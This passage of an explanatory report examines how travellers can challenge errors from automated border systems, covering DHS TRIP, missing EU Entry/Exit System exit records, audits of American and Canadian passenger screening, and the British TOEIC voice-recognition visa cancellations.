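German reviewers clear most mistaken matches without the passenger knowing. Some travellers to the United States are stopped repeatedly, and the Department of Homeland Security set up the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) for them in 2007. People of any nationality can use it free of charge after an airline refuses them boarding, officers refuse them entry or screeners repeatedly select them for extra checks.

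The applicant describes what happened in an online form and uploads a copy of an identity document. She receives a seven-digit redress control number to track the case. Staff send the complaint to whichever agency holds the relevant record, such as Customs and Border Protection for a problem at the border. If the complaint seems to involve the terrorist watchlist, they send it to the FBI-led centre that maintains the list.

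The number is also the main remedy for mistaken identity. The traveller enters it when she books a flight, and the government's screening software uses it to tell her apart from a listed person with a similar name. It does not exempt her from random checks or stop an officer from questioning her for another reason. It also does not help someone an agency has wrongly placed on the list.

At the end, the applicant gets a letter that normally tells her officials have finished their review and made any corrections they considered necessary. The letter neither confirms nor denies that she was on a watchlist, so she may not be able to tell whether officials corrected an error, found none or decided to keep her on the list, and the practical way to find out is to fly again.

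American citizens and permanent residents have had a better procedure since 2015, when the government changed its rules after losing a lawsuit over the No Fly List. If an airline refuses them boarding, they can find out through DHS TRIP whether they are on this list of people whom airlines may not carry. If they are, they can request an unclassified summary of the reasons and submit a reply. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then decides whether to keep them on the list. The government may withhold some or all of the reasons on security grounds. The procedure is not available to other foreigners or to citizens whose listing leads only to extra searches.

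Officials have mostly released figures about DHS TRIP piecemeal, in testimony, audits and court filings. The programme received well over 100,000 applications in its first decade. Officials have said that only one or two in a hundred applicants have any connection with the terrorist watchlist. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that appeals had recently taken about nine months on average, though that figure predates the new procedure.

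The share of applicants with no watchlist connection does not measure how often watchlist flags are false. Many applicants had a different problem, such as a visa record, a lost passport or random selection for checks. People whom the software correctly matched to a listing may also be less likely to apply. To judge whether the programme corrects errors, one would need to know how many applicants had a wrong record, how many of those records officials changed and whether the stops then ended.

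### How a missed exit becomes an overstay

Europe's Entry/Exit System has no single office like DHS TRIP, although EU law gives travellers a stronger right to correct a record. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), which created the system, requires it to calculate each visitor's authorised stay and alert member states when that stay has expired. Both functions depend on matching entry and exit records.

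Past the Hedge's *EES missed my exit*, a commercial guide, gives the example of Maya, who arrives in Paris on 1 May and flies home on 10 May, having used 10 of her 90 allowed days. If nobody records her exit, the count keeps running and reaches 90 on 29 July, and from 30 July the system can list her as an overstayer. If she returns on 5 August, she will appear to the guard never to have left, although she has 80 days remaining.

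The error does not clear with time. A completed trip eventually falls outside the 180-day window, but a stay with no recorded exit gains a new day for every old one that drops out. The system normally deletes a visitor's file three years after the last exit, but if no exit is recorded, it keeps the file for five years after the authorised stay ended.

A traveller is unlikely to notice at the time that their exit was not recorded. One reader told *The Connexion*, an English-language newspaper in France, about leaving Saint-Malo by ferry without a passport stamp or a biometric check. The newspaper replied in *Passport not stamped upon leaving France and no biometrics taken* that officials might still have recorded the exit correctly. Since officers no longer routinely stamp passports, a recorded departure and a missed one can look the same to the traveller.

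The EU offers an online checker that shows how many days a visitor has left. Past the Hedge warns that the checker does not display the stored dates and ignores any stay that began before 10 April 2026. A traveller who uses it before booking can spot a problem, but nobody notifies her when the system lists her as an overstayer. According to Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits* (2026), travellers therefore tend to discover the error at the next border.

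### What travellers reported in 2026

Reports of errors began before the system was fully operating. In April, The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to entry exit system glitch* (2026) described how officials wrongly barred a British traveller because of an error in Portugal. By August, Travelling for Business was reporting that some people's allowance had run down to zero while they were at home. Britain's Foreign Office changed its travel advice on 11 August to cover incorrect records.

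The Which? investigation in November made the problem of missing exits widely known, mainly through the case of Jojo Moyes. An officer at Marseille had threatened her with a fine and a two-year ban, although she had spent only 23 days in Europe. Pasola reports that the officer stopped her on her way home from a five-day trip. She had evidently entered France a few days earlier even though her stay from May was still recorded as open, so border officers do not always notice such a record or act on it in the same way.

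Dozens of Which? readers described similar problems, but not all involved a missing exit record. The traveller whom guards held for two hours between Serbia and Romania had entered through the Channel Tunnel, but nobody at Folkestone had logged the entry. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, an immigration officer told another reader that the e-gates kept rejecting him because he had several EES accounts and the gates could not determine which one to use. In early December, Rowland reported that Britons visiting France were facing fines and entry bans over wrong departure records.

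The largest count of complaints came from Gibraltar and concerned stays that should not have been recorded at all, unlike Moyes's, which was missing its exit. Under a treaty, Gibraltar's residents have been exempt from the EES since 15 July 2026 at every external Schengen border. Some border officers registered them anyway, and the government asked those affected to email it, according to *Government issues technical notice* (2026), a report by GBC, the territory's public broadcaster. By 18 November the government had received 895 emails, up from about 500 at an earlier count, according to GBC's *895 reports of incorrect EES registrations received by Government* (2026). That is about one email for every 45 of Gibraltar's roughly 40,000 residents.

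Border authorities have confirmed that such errors occur. *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)*, a page by the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee (the Dutch border police), lists duplicate files, missing entries or exits, and data that differ from a person's real movements. It attributes them to "technical or operational limitations" and warns that they can cause the days remaining to be miscalculated. The page gives no figures, but it is better evidence than any single complaint because the Marechaussee has access to the records.

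### Suspended checks and duplicate files

Many exits are most likely missing because officers stopped using the system when queues grew too long. After passengers missed flights, the EU allowed airports to suspend the EES temporarily and register travellers in an older system. Travelling for Business describes how an officer could then check a passport by hand and wave the traveller through without a stamp or an electronic exit record. If the system was working when she arrived but suspended when she left, it recorded only her entry.

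Portugal, where Moyes's exit record was missing, suspended checks several times, according to Which?'s *Will you face border queues at airports this summer*. Greece suggested that it would suspend them for British passport holders through most of the summer. Euronews' *Travel industry piles pressure on EU* (2026) reported that the emergency measures had expired by early September. Even so, Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update* lists nine countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Portugal, that had reportedly delayed full introduction and might keep suspending checks.

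The timing of the reports fits this explanation. A missed exit takes up to three months to turn into a false overstay, so departures missed in July and August would show up as overstays from October onwards, when the complaints multiplied. But publicity could have produced the same pattern by prompting people to check their records. Comparing the missing exits with the hours when each airport suspended the system would settle the question, but no authority has published such a comparison.

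Duplicate files are a separate fault that can have the same effect. If an officer records a visitor's entry in one file and her exit in another, the stay in the first file remains open. A visitor could get a second file if the software searches the stored faces and fingerprints and misses her existing one. The regulation defines a false negative identification rate for such misses, and even a low rate would create many duplicates in a system that registers millions of people.

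Two consecutive entries in the database show that an exit record is missing, because nobody can enter the Schengen area twice without leaving in between. If French officers registered Moyes's arrival in October, the system held proof that she had left after her May trip, though not of the date. Authorities could make a system correction by searching for such pairs and investigating them before the traveller reaches a guard.

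### Asking for a correction

A traveller can send her correction request to any country that uses the EES, but advice differs on which to choose. The Dutch border police direct people to the country they last entered or left, or to the first one they plan to visit. Gibraltar's government gave similar advice in October, according to GBC's *Gibraltar residents incorrectly registered on EES should contact Schengen authority* (2026). Past the Hedge recommends the country where the exit should have been recorded. These rules lead to different countries for Moyes, who last left through France but whose missing exit was in Portugal.

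The regulation does not fully resolve this. It defines the "Member State responsible" as the one that entered the data, but when an exit is missing, no country has entered it. If a visitor arrives in Paris and leaves from Lisbon without being recorded, France is responsible for the entry record, but only Portugal can explain why the exit is missing.

Next she asks the authority to give her access to her data and add the missing exit. Past the Hedge suggests making both requests in one letter, along with a request to take her name off the list of overstayers. She should not ask officials to delete a lawful stay, since deletion is for data they had no right to record. The letter needs her personal and passport details, the date and place of each crossing with a missing or incorrect record, and a copy of her evidence. The request is free. Switzerland's data protection authority publishes sample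 letters in English, France handles requests through its Interior Ministry, and the Dutch border police have their own form.

Evidence of an exit is harder to find now that passport stamps are mostly gone. The Dutch authority asks for a copy of the passport with boarding passes, tickets or other proof of the journey. A used boarding pass is better evidence than a booking, which shows only what someone planned. The airline may confirm in a letter that a traveller flew, and a stamp from the next country can prove that they left. A British citizen going home gets no stamp, though, and someone who drove onto a ferry may have little more than a receipt. None of this general guidance calls for a lawyer-certified passport copy, which Portuguese officials asked for in Moyes's case, according to Frommer's account.

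The Dutch border police warn that they may need the full 45 days to reply because of the number of requests. They also say that some functions of the EES are not yet available, so they may be unable to correct or delete data immediately. A traveller could therefore convince officials that a record is wrong and still meet a guard who sees the old one.

If the authority refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. *Complaints concering data processing*, from the Polish regulator UODO, directs her to the regulator of the country responsible for processing the data. If an EU agency such as Frontex or eu-LISA mishandled the data, the complaint goes to the European Data Protection Supervisor instead.

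Corrections can be much faster. In an account reposted on the forum of the VW California Club, a traveller named Michelle wrote to two Portuguese authorities at 7.30 one evening in April, with a scan of her passport. By 10.30 the next morning, the border police in Lisbon had sent a list of her crossings, which came to 61 days, and confirmed that she could return. She may be the same traveller as in the Spanish Eye report. The forum account is second-hand and predates the summer's complaints, but it suggests that an official with access to the right records can settle a simple dispute within hours.

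### Travelling before the record is fixed

Many people will need to travel before 45 days have passed. The Foreign Office advises travellers to try to correct the record when they next cross the border, by approaching officials with supporting evidence ready. If a guard accepts a used boarding pass as proof of departure, the border authority must record the real date and place of the crossing in the EES, according to Past the Hedge.

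This is the quickest route if it works, but the traveller may have paid for flights and a hotel before she learns whether the guard believes her. Some travellers have had to produce six months of travel history at the desk, according to Travelling for Business. A guard can refuse entry, and Spain's fines range from about €500 for less serious breaches to €10,000.

Travelling for Business therefore advises companies to keep proof of every departure for at least 180 days and to plan for 85 days instead of the full 90. The five spare days allow for small errors, such as an exit recorded late, but they do not help someone whose exit is missing, because her recorded stay keeps growing until it passes any limit.

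### The Commission's response

The European Commission maintains that the system has been fully operational since 10 April and directs people with wrong records to national data authorities, according to EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026). It also recommends the online checker, which can reveal a mistake before a trip. Which? asked about the countries still suspending checks but had received no answer when it published. The Foreign Office told Travelling for Business that "EES is an EU system" and that the authorities operating it were responsible for correcting its records.

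This division of work has a legal basis, since national officers record the crossings and are best placed to find out what happened at their own airports. It also means that each traveller has to report separately a fault that may have affected everyone on her flight. The exception is Gibraltar, whose government cannot overturn a border officer's decision but collected its residents' complaints and took them to Brussels. It is now working with the Commission on a coordinated plan to remove the wrong entries, while the opposition wants interim help for people who still have trouble travelling.

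In July the Commission promised improvements after criticism from the travel industry (Lilley, 2026, *EES*). It also announced that the system had stopped nearly 44,000 people from entering since October 2025. That total includes refusals on every ground. The Commission does not appear to have published how many of the refusals were for overstaying, or how many of those were based on a missing exit record.

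### How far complaints can be trusted

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports. If the system missed one exit in 10,000, every 10 million departures would leave 1,000 stays open. The dozens of complaints to Which? are compatible with that rate, and with one ten times lower or higher. Most people with an open stay will not find out until they travel again, and some never will. But a visitor who did overstay has a reason to blame the software, which is why officials ask for proof.

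The complaints are stronger evidence about how the correction process works. One well-documented case is enough to show that an officer can threaten a visitor with a ban because of a missing exit, and the Dutch notice shows that an accepted correction may not take effect at once. Neither shows how long a typical request takes or how often requests succeed. To show that, national authorities would have to publish how many requests they receive, grant and refuse, and how long each took.

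The people whose stories reached the press were also comparatively well placed. They were mostly British, could complain in their own language and did not need a visa. Moyes could afford a lawyer and had help from Which?, and Gibraltar's residents had a government willing to raise their cases. A visitor from Accra who needs a visa for each trip could suffer more from the same mistake. The regulation lets visa officers consult the EES to see whether an applicant used earlier visas lawfully, so a missing exit could count against her before she reaches a border guard. If the refusal form mentions only doubts about whether she would leave on time, she may not realise there is a record to correct.

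## Audits and published risk assessments

Auditors can find problems that travellers don't notice or report. They can examine the files of people who never knew that software had flagged them, and can read rules that an agency keeps secret. How much they learn depends on their legal powers and on what the agency has written down. Some agencies also publish their own assessment of a tool's risks before they start using it.

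### Face matching at American airports

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency, uses cameras at departure gates to confirm that foreign visitors have left the country. Software compares each passenger's photograph with a gallery assembled for the flight. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) examined the programme when it was running at 27 airports. The auditors visited air, sea and land crossings, read programme documents and interviewed officials. They reviewed CBP's tests of the software in operation but did not run their own.

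In those tests the software correctly identified more than 90 per cent of travellers, which exceeded CBP's accuracy goals. At 90 per cent, staff would have to check 20 people by hand on a flight of 200. The figure does not distinguish travellers the software failed to match from any it matched to someone else. CBP missed its target of photographing 97 per cent of travellers because airlines did not photograph everyone. When the American system misses a traveller's exit, it is less likely than Europe's EES to record a false overstay, because airlines also send CBP lists of departing passengers.

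Travellers could easily miss that they were entitled to decline the scan, because CBP's notices gave little information about opting out and staff did not always put them up. CBP had also audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners for compliance with its privacy rules. These audits matter because outside companies handle travellers' photographs. The department's inspector general found that CBP had failed to protect 184,000 of these images before a data breach in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020).

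GAO made five recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, agreed to all five, and GAO has since closed them.

| Recommendation | What CBP did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and current privacy notices | Created a website listing locations and explaining how to opt out | Implemented |
| Signs wherever it uses face matching | Surveyed its signs and sent out new ones | Implemented |
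| Privacy audits of partners | Adopted an audit plan and made ten assessments in fiscal years 2020 to 2022 | Implemented |
| A plan to meet the photo target | Removed the target | Not implemented |
| Alerts when performance falls too low | Set up automatic reports and weekly checks of two flights per airport | Implemented |

Progress was slow at first. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), testimony given nearly two years after the audit, listed two of the five recommendations as implemented. By then CBP was using face matching at 32 airports for departures and at every airport for international arrivals. CBP explained that it could not require airlines to photograph everyone and had too few staff to watch every gate. Given these limits, it is reasonable to think the target was unrealistic, but removing it did not make the departure records more complete.

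The weekly checks are probably the most useful change for travellers, because they can reveal a faulty camera or an incomplete gallery even if no passenger complains. GAO examined the programme's spread, privacy and performance, but did not report how long unmatched travellers waited or what officers asked them.

### How Canada selects air passengers for examination

Canada has audited its passenger screening more deeply, and its auditors have read the secret rules. Airlines send the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) data on everyone flying into the country, which came to 33.9 million travellers in 2019–20. CBSA officials write "scenarios", combinations of characteristics such as age, sex, nationality and travel pattern that they associate with a particular offence or threat. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, by the National Security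 and Intelligence Review Agency, describes what happens next:

1. Software compares every passenger with every active scenario and selects those who meet all the conditions of at least one.
2. A targeting officer looks up each selected passenger in government databases and on the internet, including social media. In possible national security cases, the officer must also ask the American border agency for information.
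3. If the officer cannot rule out the risk, he issues a "target", which tells staff at the airport to send the passenger for a second examination.
4. A border officer questions the passenger and may search her luggage or, with a manager's approval, her phone.

Scenarios are fixed rules, but officers also select passengers by hand. They pick a flight they consider risky and then choose people from the passenger list, using their own sense of what a suspicious traveller looks like.

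The first audit, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017), covered only national security scenarios. The auditors watched a demonstration, interviewed officials, and read scenarios, committee minutes and 90 passengers' files. In the year to January 2017, 188 scenarios matched about 60,000 of roughly 29 million travellers. Targeting officers cleared all but 552 of those matched (more than 99 per cent) before they reached the airport desk.

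The CBSA reported that 50.9 per cent of these targets produced a result. If that rate applies to all 552, the scenarios led to about 281 results, or roughly one for every 210 people they matched. The auditors considered even this measure generous because the agency credited national security scenarios with finding immigration problems and smuggled goods, and with inconclusive outcomes such as a request for information from another agency. The number of real security threats the scenarios found is therefore unknown.

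A match could still affect travellers after the CBSA cleared them. The CBSA automatically sent American border authorities the details of everyone who matched, and its agreements with partner agencies did not adequately limit how long those agencies could keep the data or how they could use it. The CBSA kept no active record of the people it cleared. This protects their privacy in Canada, but an innocent traveller who asked the CBSA for her file might find nothing there while a foreign agency still held data about the match.

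Officers collected far more information about passengers who became targets. About a third of the 90 files contained material from social media and other open sources, and some included printouts of whole pages with photographs of spouses, children or friends. Officers had not recorded any steps to check the accuracy of this material. One officer had written a detailed account of a traveller's post-traumatic stress disorder and medication.

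The Privacy Commissioner's office did not examine the computer systems, scenarios for smuggling or immigration offences, or what partner agencies did with the data. The CBSA agreed with the office's recommendations. It had already stopped noting tax information in targeting files in May 2017, and it promised to review each scenario's effects on privacy and human rights before using it. But it had made much the same commitment in 2016, and the auditors found that it had since launched scenarios without a formal review.

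### Why 11 of 12 scenarios fell short

NSIRA examined the programme as it ran between November 2020 and September 2021. By law it can see everything a department holds, including classified and legally privileged material, except cabinet confidences. It reviewed the templates of all the scenarios active on 26 May 2021, the supporting documents for 12 of them, and 83 targets. The published version omits the total number of active scenarios and most of the examples.

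In 11 of the 12 scenarios, the CBSA had not adequately justified the characteristics it used to select people. Several weaknesses often occurred together:

- in 11 scenarios, the documents did not establish that the pattern came from a representative number of passengers, so it might reflect only a handful of past cases;
- in nine, the agency could not find one or more of the documents it had cited;
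- in four, it relied on information more than five years old;
- in four, nothing indicated that the pattern had ever led to a confirmed offence.

The supporting material for one scenario included speculative claims from an opinion article. The documents for the twelfth scenario were much better. They linked each characteristic to a large number of confirmed offences and explained why the chosen ranges were appropriate, which shows that a scenario can meet NSIRA's standard without being made public.

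On average, a quarter of all targets led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence, but the share ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 per cent across individual scenarios. Many scenarios turned up offences other than the one they were meant to detect. Officers targeted only some of the people the software matched, and many scenarios produced a result for less than 5 per cent of everyone matched.

A low success rate does not prove that a scenario is useless, as NSIRA accepts, because some threats are rare but very serious. A better test compares targeted passengers with passengers whom officers examine at random:

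lift = share of targeted passengers with a result / share of randomly examined passengers with a result

The CBSA could not compare targeting with chance because it did not track the results of random examinations. If 25 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of random examinations produce a result, targeting is five times as effective as chance, but if both figures are 25 per cent, targeting adds nothing. The CBSA also did not track passengers it failed to target but later caught by other means, so it could not estimate its false negatives.

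Manual selection was harder to audit than the software because officers seldom recorded why they had chosen a flight or a passenger. NSIRA could clearly tell what kind of offence an officer suspected, and that it was serious enough to justify using the booking data, for only 29 of 59 targets. A written scenario can also be unjustified, but a reviewer can read it and ask for the evidence. This helps anyone who later disputes an automated selection, provided that someone independent can see the scenario.

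### Whether the targeting was discriminatory

Under Canadian discrimination law, an auditor must establish whether the agency treats people differently on a protected ground, such as national origin, age or sex, in a way that harms them. If it does, the agency must justify the difference.

NSIRA largely found against the CBSA on the first question. Some scenarios relied mainly on characteristics closely related to national origin, or added conditions, such as travelling on a passport, that were so broad they excluded few people. Taken together, the national security scenarios also focused disproportionately on one type of passenger, whose description is withheld from the published report. Reviewing the scenarios one at a time would miss this effect. The people selected lost time and privacy, and some could face the same examination on every trip.

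On the second question, the CBSA could not justify many of its choices because its documentation was weak. NSIRA still found only a risk of discrimination, not that discrimination had occurred. The CBSA did not collect the data NSIRA would have needed to decide that, such as which groups were selected, how often, and what happened to them. Poor records can therefore prevent a reviewer from finding that an agency discriminated.

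NSIRA recommended that the CBSA gather demographic data but keep it from targeting officers so that they could not use it to select people. It also wanted the CBSA to check whether people who complained of discrimination at the border had been targeted. This would link complaints to the scenarios that led to them, which passengers cannot do because they do not know which scenario they matched.

The government agreed with all five recommendations in its response, which NSIRA published. It promised to update its rules for scenarios to include the evidence for each characteristic, review its training and develop better data, but it set no deadlines. It also maintained that good reasons for its choices already existed and that the problem was documentation. This may be true of some scenarios, since officers have a large body of intelligence to draw on, but reviewers cannot test unrecorded reasons.

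The two audits suggest that the first had some effect. By 2021 the CBSA was reviewing scenarios for human rights problems, although NSIRA doubted that the reviewers clearly understood what counts as discrimination. The CBSA's targeting officers received no specific human rights training. The agency had agreed in 2017 to improve how it measured success, but a "result" still did not necessarily mean that officers had confirmed an offence.

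### People kept on Canada's no-fly list

Canada's no-fly list names people whom the public safety minister has reasonable grounds to suspect of threatening aviation or national security, or of planning to fly for the purpose of terrorism. Officials may not disclose whether someone is on it, according to Public Safety Canada's *Passenger Protect Program (PPP)*. If an airline refuses to carry someone because of the list, that person receives a letter and has 60 days to ask for removal. Nobody else can apply, according to the service description *Passenger Protect Recourse*. Someone who has not yet tried to fly, or has only faced extra screening, therefore depends on officials to notice a mistake. The law requires the minister or a delegate to review the list every 90 days.

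NSIRA's *Review of the Passenger Protect Program and Secure Air Travel Act*, published in February 2026, found that everyone on the list had met the legal test when first added, but that the minister's delegate made errors when later deciding whether to keep people on it. According to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM, the delegate renewed six listings without the necessary grounds. The delegate had decided to remove two of these people, then kept them on the list without any new information. In a third case, the official summary clearly indicated that the person did not meet the test. The delegate kept the remaining three on grounds unrelated to the law's criteria. NSIRA also found that officials missed the 90-day deadline six times.

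The software did not cause any of these problems. Centralised passenger screening had reduced mistaken matches. But if officials have wrongly kept a person on the list, more accurate matching makes the airline more likely to stop her.

No listed person could have found these errors alone, because finding them required access to the case summaries and the delegate's earlier decisions. NSIRA made ten recommendations, including that officials record their reasons whenever the minister or delegate rejects a proposal to keep or remove someone, and that they keep a complete record of every confirmed match and what followed. NSIRA cannot itself remove a name from the list.

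### Supervision of the EU's border databases

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU agencies that run the shared border databases, while national regulators oversee the police and border officers who enter the data. Under the EES regulation, both must arrange audits at least every three years. The EES started operating in October 2025, so a national audit could meet the deadline as late as October 2028, although some travellers' exits are already missing from the records.

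Independent auditors have found that errors in the older databases are hard to correct centrally. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors reported that monthly checks of the Schengen Information System, which held about 82 million records, produced about 3 million warnings of possible data problems. Not every warning meant an error that would harm someone. eu-LISA, which ran the checks, could not correct the records itself because only the country that enters an alert may change it.

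The public often sees little of what the EDPS finds. In July 2025 Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports described a confidential EDPS audit of the Schengen Information System. According to the leaked documents, the system had thousands of security weaknesses that the auditors rated serious, and too many accounts had administrator-level access. The journalists found no evidence that anyone had stolen data. Publishing full details of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers, but travellers could learn from a summary whether unauthorised people were able to read or alter their records.

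Unlike GAO and NSIRA, the EDPS can issue binding orders, and its audit of Frontex led to a formal reprimand in January 2025. On a 2022 visit, the auditors examined how Frontex handled information from interviews with people who had just crossed the border. They found that it routinely sent Europol data about suspected smugglers and other suspects without assessing in each case whether Europol needed it. Frontex ended the routine transfers after receiving the audit report. The people named in those interviews were unlikely to know that Europol had their data, so few could have complained.

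For a December 2025 report on how organisations prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed people who develop, use or study AI in five fields, including asylum and policing. Many gave careful thought to data protection but much less to other rights, and they often relied on human oversight to deal with the remaining risks. Such interviews cannot establish whether a particular asylum tool works properly.

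### Assessments before a tool is used

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before putting a system into production. An audit normally comes later, after the system has affected many people. Some of the questions measure possible harm, while others give credit for precautions such as testing, consultation and a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available credit receives a 15 per cent reduction in the system's impact score. A system that initially scores 55 per cent can therefore drop from level 3 to level 2, which removes the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

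The CBSA has been testing a tool called the Traveller Compliance Indicator at land crossings. It uses records of past crossings to score how likely each traveller is to comply with border rules, and officers can consider the score when deciding whom to examine further. The directive does not cover systems in a test environment, but it is debatable whether that exemption applies to a trial that scores real people.

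The questionnaire asks whether people can challenge the decision, but a department could answer yes by pointing to its ordinary complaints procedure. Because the search would be over before anyone read the complaint, this procedure would help a driver only if staff could see the score and correct it before the next crossing.

The tool may also have the problem that NSIRA found in air travel. Officers discover offences mainly among the people they choose to examine, so a model trained on those results will partly learn whom officers already suspected. If the CBSA examined some travellers at random and recorded the results, it could train the model on better data and measure how much better the model is than random selection at finding offences.

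In April 2018 Radio New Zealand reported that immigration officials were testing a model of people in the country unlawfully. The model used characteristics such as age, sex and country of origin to predict who was likely to commit crimes or run up hospital debts, so that officials could deport those people first. The immigration minister halted the trial after accusations of racial profiling. This system correction happened far faster than anything that followed from the Canadian audits, but it depended on a reporter learning about the model.

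The government then reviewed algorithms across 14 public agencies and in July 2020 launched the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand. Agencies that sign it, including the ministry responsible for immigration, promise to explain their algorithms in plain language, check for bias, name a contact for public enquiries and provide a way to challenge decisions. These promises match several of the conditions for a successful challenge. However, the charter is voluntary, and no regulator can penalise an agency for breaking it.

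### The cuts to Homeland Security's oversight offices

The main recent change in the United States has been the loss of staff who investigate complaints. On 21 March 2025 DHS told nearly all the employees of three internal oversight offices that it was abolishing their jobs. One of them, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, investigated complaints of discrimination against travellers. Another helped people with immigration applications, and the third monitored detention centres. A department spokeswoman said the offices had created "roadblocks to enforcement".

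In *Denouncing Into the Void*, Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson (2026) compare staffing before the cuts with staffing in December 2025. They write for two advocacy organisations, one of which regularly files complaints with these offices, but their staffing figures come from an official's sworn testimony. The civil rights office went from 147 people to two full-time employees, a new chief and 25 to 30 contractors. The detention office went from 118 people to five, and the immigration ombudsman's office from 40 to two.

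At the time of the cuts, the civil rights office had 778 complaints under investigation or awaiting review. Some alleged that officers at border crossings had discriminated against travellers based on national origin or religion. The office no longer accepts complaints by email or post, and its web form is only in English. The share of complaints it investigates directly has fallen from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent, according to court records cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman*.

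The office was already weak before 2025. It could recommend changes but not order them, and it entered about 70 per cent of complaints in a database without investigating them. Of 72 complaints that one shelter on the Mexican border submitted between 2020 and 2022, 28 went no further than the database, and in another 28 cases the office stopped replying. Staff could still search the database for patterns that no single complaint would reveal. Few people now remain to do that work, although DHS has since given immigration officers a face-matching phone app called Mobile Fortify.

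Three organisations sued to restore the offices. In May 2025 a judge declined to block the dismissals but ordered DHS to post notices that the offices remained open, according to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a final ruling that the closures were unlawful. That May the department reportedly told staff it was closing the detention office for lack of funding, though the law that created the office remains in force. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were planning wide-ranging inquiries into the department.

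GAO and the DHS inspector general still audit the department. GAO works for Congress, so DHS cannot dismiss its staff, and the inspector general has about 700 employees. Neither replaces an office that takes up individual travellers' civil rights complaints. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, has also shrunk. Its staff report *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025) names only one board member, and it covers airport security checkpoints rather than border control.

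### Using an audit to challenge a decision

An audit can give a traveller evidence she could not gather herself. A passenger whom Canadian officers repeatedly examine could cite NSIRA's finding that 11 of the 12 scenarios it examined lacked adequate justification, and argue that a court or complaints body should review the scenario she matched. The finding would not prove that officers had wrongly singled her out, because she cannot tell which scenario selected her or whether NSIRA examined it.

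Agencies could help the people affected by a faulty rule without publishing the rule or telling a suspect about an investigation. After a critical audit, officials could identify everyone the rule had selected, delete the resulting flags from their files and ask foreign partners to do the same. None of the Canadian recommendations on passenger targeting requires such a search through past cases, so better rules may protect future passengers while old flags remain in other agencies' databases.

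Audits also take time. NSIRA studied targeting several years after the Privacy Commissioner found similar weaknesses, and by then many of the passengers involved had long since finished their journeys. Delay does more harm when officials have already cancelled people's visas. Britain's National Audit Office reported on the Home Office's use of voice recognition evidence against foreign students in 2019, five years after the cancellations began.

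## The British visa cancellations based on voice recognition

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) concerns the largest documented set of appeals against an automated immigration accusation. Software and human listeners classified more than 33,000 English tests as taken by stand-ins for visa applicants in Britain. The Home Office cancelled or refused visas on that basis, and some of the resulting appeals came more than a decade after the tests.

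From 2011, ETS, an American non-profit organisation, offered the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC) to visa applicants under a Home Office licence. Other businesses ran the test centres. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast secret footage from two of them. Candidates stepped aside while better English speakers took their speaking tests, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal's leading judgment on these cases, summarises evidence that clients paid £500 for a guaranteed pass, about three times the official fee.

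### From recordings to accusations

ETS then searched its recordings of speaking tests for voices that appeared under more than one name.

1. Software flagged 58,464 possible cases among 66,471 tests taken in Britain and abroad.
2. Two trained listeners checked each case separately. They confirmed 58 per cent and had at least some doubt about the rest.
3. ETS looked at the pattern of results at each centre and reclassified some tests.

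Of the 58,459 tests taken in Britain, ETS classed 58 per cent as "invalid", meaning it believed someone else had spoken in the candidate's place. It classed 39 per cent as "questionable", often because the test centre had many invalid results, and cleared 2,222 tests.

The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, told them to leave immediately and did not let them retake the test. People with questionable results could stay until their visas expired and had to pass another test to extend them.

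By the end of March 2019 the government had forcibly removed about 2,500 people whom it linked to invalid or questionable results. Another 7,200 had left voluntarily, and border officers had refused re-entry to almost 400. Some of these people may have left for unrelated reasons, but the count may also be too low because it covers only people whom officials confidently matched to ETS's lists.

Officials did little to test the evidence before acting on it. None of the five civil servants who visited ETS in June 2014 was an expert in voice recognition, and the Home Office did not commission an expert report until 2016. The APPG on TOEIC (2019), a group of MPs formed to represent the students, reported that the Home Office had consulted experts at a confidential meeting in August 2014. Peter French, a specialist in speech analysis who attended, told the MPs that the experts had asked for technical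 details and never received them.

### Rival estimates of the error rate

In 2015, the National Union of Students commissioned Philip Harrison, who suggested that the software could have misclassified between 1 and 20 per cent of recordings and that listeners could have been wrong up to 30 per cent of the time. Half of the few recordings he heard were too poor in quality for voice recognition. He estimated that ETS could have misclassified up to 2,000 people, which is roughly 20 per cent of 30 per cent of the invalid results.

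In his 2016 report for the Home Office, French estimated that the rate of false positives was well below 1 per cent. He started from a 2 per cent error rate in an ETS pilot on a similar English test. The listeners had rejected 42 per cent of the software's matches, so he reasoned that they must have removed most of its mistakes.

Both estimates rest on assumptions because neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and ETS had not run a pilot or a control group for TOEIC. The listeners were checking matches that software had already proposed, so automation bias may have led them to confirm some false ones, although they did reject many.

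Even a reliable error rate would not directly give the share of accusations that were wrong. Let N be the number of tests, h the share that candidates took honestly, f the share of honest tests that ETS wrongly classed as invalid, and A the number of accusations. Then

share of accusations that are wrong = Nhf / A

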